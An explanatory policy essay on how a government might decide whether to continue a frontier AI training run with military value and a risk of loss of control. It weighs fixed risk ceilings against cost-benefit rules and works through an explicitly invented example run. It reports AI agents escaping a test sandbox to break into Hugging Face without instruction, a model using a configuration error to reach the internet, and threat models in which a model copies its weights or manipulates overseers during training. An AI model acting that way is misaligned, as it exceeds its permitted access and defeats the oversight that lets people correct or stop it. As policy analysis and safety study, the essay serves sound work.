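# How a state might decide whether to continue an AI training run that promises weapons capability and risks loss of control

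## The decision and an example to test the rules on

Developers produce a frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time, in a training run, a computation that uses a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. They choose the size of the run and the data that goes into it, but they do not choose the model's abilities in any detail, and they discover those abilities largely by testing. So a run can reach a point where the people in charge expect it to produce a model that would be very useful to their armed forces but that they may not be able to control.

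If those people answer to a government, whether to continue becomes a national security question. Here, a "national programme" means either a project the government owns or a company's project it has the power to direct or halt. The government may lose a military advantage if it stops the run, and may cause a disaster that spreads beyond its borders if it continues. A rival state may also have its own run and not intend to wait.

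### The call for a national programme, and what exists now

The best-known proposal for such a programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive domain. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology.

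No programme of that kind has followed, at least in public. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. US officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to fields such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch, notes that the mission is not an attempt to train a bigger chatbot. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19.

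Washington has also moved closer to the AI companies. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that he was open to partial public ownership of AI firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither step puts the government in charge of a training run. The publicly known frontier runs belong to companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There is less evidence about China, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

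A fully state-run frontier project therefore remains hypothetical, and the more immediate case is a government that puts pressure on a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a state-run project in the United States without taking a position on whether it would be wise. The government might establish one through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel firms to accept defence contracts, though the practical extent of that power is disputed. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is plainly poor on ownership at least, because the US Army ran the bomb project, whereas private firms hold most of the chips and employ most of the people that a frontier run needs.

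### How a run proceeds and where it can stop

The engineering is much the same whoever directs the run. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the computer processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Many of these tasks require tools that let the model run code, open files and sometimes reach a network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) places frontier reinforcement learning among the company's highest-risk work because it can combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems.

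The developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which makes it feasible to stop a run partway through. A team that pauses can load the last checkpoint months later and continue training, or abandon the run.

The state's earliest chance to stop the run is before it starts, when there is no model to test. Forecasters extrapolate from smaller models and from the developers' planned computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse gives several reasons to distrust these forecasts: some abilities surprise even the developers, the relation between computing power and performance is poorly understood, and progress may come in jumps. Forecasts about control are even less reliable, because they rest mostly on how earlier models behaved.

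During the run, developers can test the model at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the technical teams of a national project report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set factor, and whenever the model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. At the time of that proposal, in September 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But these tests measure only the model as it stands, and further training may add the ability that matters.

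A third chance comes before a further round of training, as in a recent case at OpenAI. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, the company's models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and in the meantime used smaller runs and tests to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Small runs like these give developers some idea of how more training will change a model's behavior before they commit to the full run. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement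 learning run.

The last decision before the model does real work is whether to let the developer's own staff use it. By then testers can examine the complete model, but they still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after they ran into new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught. A developer can also learn late that a model has military value. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability, the top level on its own scale, in Astra, an unreleased model that it was already training and testing.

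OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds another stage, release to outside customers. A defence ministry might never release its model, so for a national programme internal use would be the deployment, and a check placed just before public release might never happen. Even a check before internal use could come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model could escape control during training by copying its weights to other machines, manipulating the people who oversee it, or speeding up AI research until nobody can follow what it is doing. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows for this by requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whatever the plans for deployment.

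Halting the machines is the easy part of a pause. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though it covers only the company's own research infrastructure and could not stop a copy running elsewhere. A pause also takes money and time. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and outside experts put the computing bill for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The lost time would matter far more to a government than sums like these, but the pauses so far have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI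 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Nobody has yet tried a pause of many months with a rival close behind.

### Military value and loss of control

"Military-relevant capability" covers several kinds of work. In cyber operations, a model finds flaws in an adversary's software, or finds and repairs them in one's own. In weapons research, it shortens the cycle of design, simulation and testing. In intelligence, it sifts more intercepted messages and images than analysts could review, and in planning, it works out logistics and courses of action faster than a human staff. A general model that is good at programming and science and can keep working on a long task will have some of each of these capabilities, even if its developer didn't build it for war.

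"Loss of control" is a harder term, because people who use it often mean different things. In US defence documents it can refer to an enemy seizing a weapon, or to secret information going astray. Among AI researchers it means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system, but some definitions add that there must be no clear way back and others do not. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote the *Loss of Control Playbook* for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no definition that officials could act on. They turned to concrete scenarios instead, took twelve from the literature, and placed each on two axes. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then divided the range into three degrees:

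- Deviation: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and whose economic cost stays below the line at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage or suffering, and that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: an event of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

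The *Playbook* acknowledges that the boundaries are approximate, but the scale helps distinguish different kinds of event. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a Deviation. It gives a government some evidence about how models behave under test but little about the odds of a catastrophe. The scale leaves out human disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs, because Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain for their method. A government would surely want to count that among the worst outcomes.

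The same run raises both forecasts mostly because the skills overlap. A model that can find an unknown flaw in an enemy's network can look for one in the software that confines it. After the September incident, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found flaws that its engineers had not known about. This was useful defensive work, but it also showed what such agents can do to their own containment. Persistence raises both forecasts too. A model that keeps trying for hours or days can solve problems that defeat one that stops sooner, but it also has more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face in the July break-in.

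How much damage a system can do depends partly on what its users connect it to and what they allow it to do without approval. Stix and colleagues recommend keeping both to the minimum that the task requires, but a military commander who wants speed will be tempted to give the system more access and autonomy than that.

Even so, the two forecasts need not rise together. A model that is able to escape may not be disposed to, and developers can work on its disposition or its containment while leaving its other abilities largely intact. If they could not, pausing a run for safety work would have little point.

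### The example run

The following case and all its numbers are invented so that different rules can be tested on the same facts. The numbers are not estimates of any real programme's risk.

A national programme is halfway through a training run. The finished model has a 60% chance of major weapons capability, whether the programme finishes it now or later. If the programme carries on, it will finish ahead of its rival, with a 2% risk of catastrophic loss of control. It could instead pause for six months of safety work, which would cut that risk to 0.5%. During the pause, the rival would have a 25% chance of finishing first, and because it takes less care, it would run a 4% risk.

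| | Finish now | Pause six months, then finish |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme's model has major weapons capability | 60% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe from the programme's run, if it finishes first | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the rival finishes first | 0% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe from the rival's run, if it finishes first | does not arise | 4% |

"Catastrophic" here means permanent. It covers the Strict degree and the lasting disempowerment that the *Playbook* sets aside. The figures exclude bounded events, although a real government would worry about them a good deal.

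Two other simplifications affect the result more. The example counts only the risk from the run that finishes first, so if the rival wins, its 4% replaces the programme's 0.5%. In reality the loser might well finish too, which would add a second risk. The example also treats each probability as known, which it wouldn't be for any government. Stix and colleagues declined to put a likelihood on any of their scenarios.

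The state could use one of five rules to decide whether to continue the run. Under a fixed risk ceiling, the run must stop if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a figure set in advance, however much military capability the model would provide. Under a cost-benefit rule, the state compares the military gain from finishing now with the expected loss from a catastrophe and chooses the option with the better balance. A rival-conditional rule permits the run if stopping would leave the total risk as high or higher because a rival would go ahead. Staged approval lets the run proceed one stage at a time, and before each new stage the developers must show evidence, of a kind specified in advance, that they can control the model. The last rule forbids the run unless the rival has also accepted restraints.

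## First position: a fixed ceiling on the risk

If a run's estimated risk exceeds the fixed ceiling, the run stops until the developers bring the estimated risk back below it. The ceiling is the same whether the model could win a war or would only slightly improve a radar.

### Why no gain should buy off the limit

Much of the case for a ceiling depends on when it is set. Halfway through a run, the state has spent a lot of money, the armed forces are making plans for the model, and intelligence officers are reporting on the rival's progress. If the rule lets officials weigh the military gain, anyone who wants to continue can reopen the question by raising the estimate of that gain. Few outsiders can challenge the estimate, because most of it is secret. Under a ceiling set earlier, officials don't consider the gain at all.

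US policy already shows the pressure to continue. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who starts from that premise will find grounds to continue almost any run.

There is also a moral argument about who bears the risk. One state would get most of the military benefit from the run, but a permanent catastrophe would fall on everybody, including people in neutral countries who had no say. Most people think a soldier may accept a high chance of death for himself, but far fewer think he may impose that chance on a stranger because his own side would gain. A bigger gain doesn't help, since the stranger still doesn't receive it. Governments do impose some risk on people who haven't agreed to it, for example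 by licensing power stations and airlines, which is why the ceiling is above zero. They usually limit such risks, though nuclear arsenals are an awkward exception.

A ceiling is also fairly easy to check. An auditor needs the risk estimate, the evidence behind it and the permitted figure, but not the classified assessment of the weapon's military value. A legislature or an ally could therefore spot a breach without learning the state's military plans. This works only if the estimate is reliable, and it is doubtful whether anyone can show that an AI system's risk is very small.

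The argument for a fixed ceiling assumes that the catastrophe would be worse than any defeat the ceiling might lead to. Countries can recover from defeat, as Germany and Japan did after 1945, but not from extinction. According to a famous story, a leader of the Manhattan Project reasoned this way.

### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, one of the group, asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, who was in the group and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described these events in a 1991 interview,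 which Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

The limit comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck's account of a conversation with Compton, published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reproduces the main passages. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also wrote that he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown more than about three chances in a million that the explosion would vaporise the earth. By her account, the calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued.

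If this is true, it is an unusually clear example of a ceiling. Compton would have given up the bomb if the risk had been too high, even though the United States was at war and its scientists feared that Germany was building the same weapon.

But it may well not be true. Buck paraphrased the limit. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) points out that many of the remarks she did quote match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place.

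Bethe rejected the figure entirely. After the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He had been a little more cautious soon after the war, when, as *Time* reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1991 interview he said that his first calculation, in 1942, had shown it to be "incredibly unlikely", that better calculations later ruled it out, and that Compton had seen neither.

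The surviving calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic test, although Bethe said the physicists had settled the matter before the test. The three compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made disaster more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse practically every time they collided hard enough.

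Even on these assumptions, the air would always lose more energy than the reactions produced. At 11 billion kelvin, far hotter than any bomb, it would lose about a thousand times as much. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at roughly ten times that temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to such a temperature. If one had, the electrons would have lost still more energy to light through Compton scattering. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. They added that, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, further work was "highly desirable".

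So LA-602 gives a margin of safety as a ratio of energies, not odds of three in a million or any other odds. Later writers have also garbled Buck's number. Horgan reports it as "one in three million", which is a ninth of three in a million. The story is still popular. In their foreword to the 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, retired general Jack Shanahan and think-tank head Philip Reiner tell it as fact and describe the survey as a search for a "Compton Constant" for AI.

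One can agree with the view Buck attributed to Compton whether or not Compton held it. But the episode is very weak evidence that a government at war would obey a ceiling, because the risk turned out to be nil and the limit never stopped anything. The physicists also had equations for how hot air gains and loses energy, whereas nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a model that hasn't finished training.

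### The limits for nuclear launches

US space policy offers a better precedent. Some spacecraft carry radioactive material for heat or electricity, and a few designs carry a reactor. If the rocket fails, people on the ground could receive a dose of radiation. The Trump administration's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), a presidential memorandum usually called NSPM-20, describes this technology as vital to American "dominance and strategic leadership in space". It still sets limits on the probability of accidents, and these become stricter as the dose rises. Doses are in rem; an average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.

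| Dose to any member of the public | Highest probability of such an accident |
|---|---|
| Over 25 millirem but under 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

The memorandum also determines who may approve a launch. In Tier I, which covers smaller amounts of radioactive material, the head of the agency sponsoring the mission decides. Tier II covers larger amounts, reactors that use low-enriched uranium, and missions with at least a one-in-a-million chance of giving someone 5 to 25 rem. The agency head still decides, but only after a board drawn from several departments reviews the safety analysis. A mission goes into Tier III if the chance of giving anyone more than 25 rem is at least one in a million, or if its reactor uses any fuel other than low-enriched uranium. Government launches in this tier need the President's authorisation, although the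 director of the White House science office may grant it for missions that don't come from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

The White House therefore becomes involved in a risky launch well before the risk reaches the limit. For the highest doses, the President's office becomes involved at a risk of one in a million, and the limit is one in 100,000. A government could copy this for AI by setting a low risk threshold at which more senior officials take over the decision, and a higher one at which the run must end.

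NSPM-20 is weaker than the table suggests, however. Its limits are guidelines that planners "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" a mission meets, and the text doesn't forbid a President to approve a launch that exceeds them. The review board assesses the quality of the safety analysis but doesn't carry out its own, and the sponsoring agency may restrict who attends a review when national security requires it. A military AI programme would probably want to restrict attendance in this way for every run.

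The strictest limit in NSPM-20, a US government guideline, applies to an accident that gives a single member of the public a large dose of radiation. The example run's 2% risk of a permanent catastrophe is 2,000 times that limit, and the 0.5% risk that remains after a pause is 500 times the limit. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million is only about three times stricter than the one in NSPM-20, so it is less extreme than it can sound.

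### The charge that AI developers have dropped nuclear standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers are using the idea of an arms race with China to escape the safety standards that engineers developed during the real arms race with the Soviet Union. They cite Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the level people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower. He thought Truman had been right to use nuclear weapons against Japan, but he also believed that in a democracy the engineer's job ends with calculating the risk, and that the public, through its institutions, should decide how much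 of it to accept.

Established industries make a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated step, against a threshold that someone else has set. If no public threshold exists, the company that writes the safety case also chooses how many deaths are tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both, and they single out the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These frameworks refer to models not causing "large-scale catastrophe" or not undermining safety measures, but they don't define those terms or attach a probability to them.

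That is a good argument for a public ceiling. It is less convincing as proof that the developers' limits are weaker than the nuclear ones, because without a number there is nothing to compare. The unstated limit might be lax or strict, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

Khlaaf and Myers West are also difficult to cite in support of a ceiling on loss of control. They call existential risk from AI speculative, and they object to judging a general model in the abstract rather than a particular system in a particular use. The first objection is weaker since the Hugging Face break-in, but the second is still a problem. A nuclear engineer calculates the risk of one reactor design on one site, while a half-trained general model has no fixed use. They also accept that a society may need years or decades to agree on its tolerance for a new risk. No government will wait that long in the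 middle of a run, so the work would have to start well before one.

### What limit would officials choose?

The 2026 survey gives some idea of the numbers that people in national security would choose. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries.

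The team recruited a convenience sample of 111 people through its own professional contacts and respondents' suggestions, so the results can't be taken to represent US officials in general, let alone officials elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already regard AI as an important policy problem. The work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. However, the lead author noted at the launch event that the survey closed just before the Hugging Face break-in (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), so respondents may have expressed less concern than they would have afterwards.

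One question, in the report's paraphrase, asked for the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. But the answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. Respondents also split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI. At the launch, the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, but a median of 33% doesn't support that description.

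This 33% isn't comparable to the 2% in the example run, because "outside human control" could cover anything from an agent straying into the wrong network to the end of human government. On a loose reading, someone could say it happened in July, a few days after the survey closed.

Another question, more relevant to a risk ceiling, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1%.

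The survey then asked what level of catastrophic risk society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, said less than 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give a limit. The remaining 15% or so presumably chose a limit between 1% and 5%. The wording is slightly unclear, because the report's text refers to the risk that society should accept, while the chart's caption refers to the level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. Someone who would tolerate a risk of up to 1% might choose one option under the first wording and the next higher option under the second.

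Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both the catastrophe and acceptable-risk questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it lower. The survey's headline result, that 61% consider the risk at or above the level they would accept, combines the first two groups.

The percentages correspond to 25, 9 and 22 people, so the 61% is 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took part. Shanahan and Reiner therefore go too far when they write in the foreword of "a majority of respondents". The 9 people in the middle may not have expected more risk than they would accept, since someone who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4% could fall in the same range for both answers. The survey does show that 25 of the 56 thought the danger was clearly greater than society should bear, which is still remarkable for a group who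 have mostly made their careers in national security.

The survey is much less useful for choosing the number. A 1% ceiling would be too lax for a large group of respondents and much too strict for another. They agree far more about particular acts, with 96% saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Such bans would be useful once a model exists, but they don't help a government decide whether to finish training one.

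### From a total to a single run

The survey question covered the risk from all AI everywhere until 2050, but a government has to decide about one run at a time. To set a ceiling for a single run, it has to treat the total as a budget and divide it.

Suppose a government will accept a 1% total chance of catastrophe and expects ten independent, equally risky runs. If each run has a probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance that all ten end safely is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equal to 1% gives a *p* of about 0.1005%. Dividing 1% by ten gives nearly the same figure, 0.1%. Division is also safer, because the total risk can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, even if the same hidden flaw affects several of the models.

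A government can easily make the opposite mistake of treating a 1% limit on each run as a 1% ceiling on its total risk. Over ten runs, it would accept a total risk of about 9.6%, or about 18% if each run carried the example run's 2% risk.

Equal shares are the simplest arrangement, but a government might give a larger share to the run it needs most, or keep more in reserve for later models, which could be more dangerous. It would also have to define a run strictly, or a programme could divide one long run into two and claim two shares. It can't know how many runs there will be, especially if other countries have their own. If there are thirty runs instead of the expected ten, a share of 0.1% each allows a total risk of nearly 3%.

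### The example run under three ceilings

The example run carries a 2% risk now, or 0.5% after a pause. Whether a fixed ceiling permits the run depends on how high the ceiling is and on whether the limit applies to this run alone or to ten equal runs together.

| Ceiling | If it covers this run alone | If it covers ten equal runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Finish now | Pause, then finish (about 0.5% allowed per run) |
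| 1% | Pause, then finish | Do not finish, even after the pause (about 0.1% allowed) |
| Three in a million | Do not finish, even after the pause | Do not finish, even after the pause |

A 5% ceiling for the single run has no effect here because the risk is already below it. The programme may finish at once, and the ceiling gives it no reason to spend six months on work that would remove three-quarters of the danger. The 1% ceiling produces the most useful result, since it forces the six-month pause and then lets the programme finish. Under a ceiling of three in a million, the risk after the pause is still more than 1,600 times the limit, so the run stops for good unless the developers find a very different way to make it safe.

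The table also shows that the decision depends on what the ceiling covers. Two governments could both announce a 5% limit, and one would finish the training run now while the other would pause. After the pause, the second would only just be allowed to finish.

None of these verdicts accounts for the rival, because the ceiling applies only to what the programme itself does. It leaves out the 25% chance that the rival finishes first during the pause, at a risk of 4%. If the programme gave up altogether and the rival finished, the world would face twice the risk that the ceiling ruled out. Some defenders of ceilings accept this because they think a state is responsible only for the dangers it creates. That is a reasonable view about blame, but it won't satisfy anyone who cares mainly about whether the catastrophe happens.

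### Is any number arbitrary?

A critic can also ask why the limit should be 1% and not 0.8% or 2%. Nothing special happens at 1%, no theory produces that figure, and the officials surveyed disagreed widely. If the number is arbitrary, it seems strange to let it override a serious argument about national defence.

Part of the reply is that most useful limits are arbitrary at the margin. No fact about roads makes 50 kilometres an hour right and 52 wrong, but drivers and police still need one figure, set before anyone is in a hurry. Likewise, the main purpose of a ceiling on a training run is to make it hard for people under pressure to change their minds quietly, and a slightly wrong number does this about as well as the perfect one.

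Two comparisons help narrow the choice of ceiling. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so if the catastrophe killed everyone, a 5% risk would mean about 400 million expected deaths, a 1% risk about 80 million, and a risk of three in a million about 24,000. The second comparison is with Starr's upper bound for nuclear power. If the run counts as a single year's exposure, a 1% ceiling would allow it to expose every person alive to 100 times the risk of death that Starr thought a power industry could justify. Extinction would also rule out any later generations, so it is hard to see why the limit for it should be looser than his. These comparisons don't determine an exact ceiling, but they make 5% very hard to defend and suggest a limit well below 1%.

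The figures that are easiest to justify by nuclear standards are so low that perhaps no frontier run could meet them, in which case the ceiling would be a ban. Some supporters would be content with that and would tell developers to come back with better evidence. A government that wants a rule that allows some runs will have to choose a higher number and admit that it is asking the public to accept far more risk from AI than from a reactor.

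A fixed ceiling also handles runs near the limit poorly. With a 1% ceiling, a run with a 0.9% risk and almost no military value passes, while a run with a 1.1% risk fails even if it would probably prevent a war. A government can fix the first problem by refusing pointless runs that meet the limit, but it can't fix the second without considering the benefits, which the ceiling leaves out. Refusing a run just over the limit looks right if the benefit is a few months' lead over a rival, since nobody should risk humanity's survival for that. It looks much less obvious if the model might prevent a nuclear war, because refusing then also risks a catastrophe, which the ceiling doesn't count.

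## Second position: weigh the military gain against the expected loss

A government that follows a cost-benefit rule counts the war a model might prevent as well as the catastrophe it might cause. For each option, it multiplies every possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the lowest total. Officials already compare ordinary spending programmes in a similar way. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 guidance that tells US agencies how to do this.

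Supporters of the rule point out that delay is dangerous too, because a rival may finish during a pause and the models already in use stay in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the danger of running the current one, which continues. Restrictions can also do harm. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes risk regulation as having both benefits and countervailing harms, much like the technologies themselves.

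A 1% ceiling requires the example run's six-month pause whether the rival's chance of finishing first is 25% or 95%. Under a cost-benefit rule, the decision can depend on that chance, and most people would want it to.

### The break-even ratio

The calculation needs two quantities in the same unit, such as lives or money. V is the harm to the state if the rival gets the weapons capability first, and L is the harm of a permanent catastrophe. The decision depends only on how many times larger L is than V.

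Pausing gives the rival a 25% chance of finishing first. If the rival's model, like the programme's own, has a 60% chance of major weapons capability, the expected cost of the pause is:

0.6 × 0.25 × V = 0.15V

The pause also cuts the programme's own risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%. That saves 1.5 percentage points, or 0.015L. Finishing now is the better choice only if the cost of pausing is greater than the saving:

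0.15V > 0.015L, so L < 10V

The break-even ratio is therefore 10. If a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as losing the lead, the programme should pause. (This slightly understates the saving, because the programme runs the 0.5% risk only if it finishes first. Allowing for that lowers the ratio to about 9.2.)

A state that cares about outcomes should count the rival's risk as well. If the programme pauses, the total risk is:

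0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 0.5% = 1.375%

Finishing now carries a 2% risk, so pausing reduces the risk by only 0.625 percentage points. The break-even ratio rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.00625 = 24. Pausing has become less attractive because some of the risk then comes from a more careless rival.

Suppose L is the death of all 8 billion people. At a ratio of 24, finishing now is right only if letting the rival get the capability first would be at least as bad as about 330 million deaths, or four to five times the toll of the Second World War. That is a high threshold, because V is an average over everything the rival might do with its advantage, including nothing. A government might still think V is that large if it expects defeat to bring nuclear war or permanent tyranny.

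The state can assess giving up the run in the same way. If the rival would then certainly finish, giving up loses 0.6V and leaves a 4% risk, so it is worse than finishing now on both counts. If the state counts only its own risk, giving up removes the 0.5% risk that remains with pausing but loses another 0.45V, which is worthwhile if L exceeds 90V.

### How far the verdict moves

The table shows how the break-even ratio changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. "Finish now" means that pausing would raise the total risk, so no value of L could justify pausing.

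| Input changed | Ratio counting only the programme's risk | Ratio counting the rival's risk too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24 |
| Chance of weapons capability, 60% to 30% | 5 | 12 |
| Chance of weapons capability, 60% to 100% (it can't double) | 17 | 40 |
| Chance that the rival finishes first, 25% to 12.5% | 5 | 7 |
| Chance that the rival finishes first, 25% to 50% | 20 | Finish now |
| Risk of finishing now, 2% to 1% | 30 | Finish now |
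| Risk of finishing now, 2% to 4% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Risk after the pause, 0.5% to 0.25% | 8.6 | 18 |
| Risk after the pause, 0.5% to 1% | 15 | 60 |
| Rival's risk, 4% to 2% | 10 | 13 |
| Rival's risk, 4% to 8% | 10 | Finish now |

Under the original figures, a state that considers a catastrophe 30 times as bad as losing the lead and counts the rival's risk should pause. Five of the ten changes would reverse that decision, as would doubling V or halving L, since either would lower the state's ratio from 30 to 15. Errors of this size are quite likely in any real forecast.

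The risk after the pause depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the example run, six months of research is assumed to halve the risk twice. That is close to the pace in Gan's scenario, where a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. But Gan fitted that pace to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than to measurements. If the research were half as productive, the pause would reduce the example run's risk only to 1%, and the break-even ratio would rise from 24 to 60.

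### Money already spent and the value of waiting

Money already spent on a run should not affect the decision to continue, though officials will point to it halfway through, because it is gone whether the programme finishes, pauses or gives up. Suppose that the first half cost $10 billion and the second half will cost another $10 billion. The decision should take into account the second $10 billion, but not the first. It should also take into account the usefulness of the half-trained model, which saves the programme from starting again. A pause doesn't waste the money already spent, since the team can reload the checkpoint and carry on.

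The break-even calculation also leaves out the value of being able to resume after a pause. A state that pauses can still finish the run later, but it can't undo a permanent catastrophe. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea that the chance to learn more is an extra reason to postpone an irreversible step. Economists call the value of that chance "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. A country can keep the forest until it learns what the forest is worth and then decide whether to clear it, but it can't reverse the clearing.

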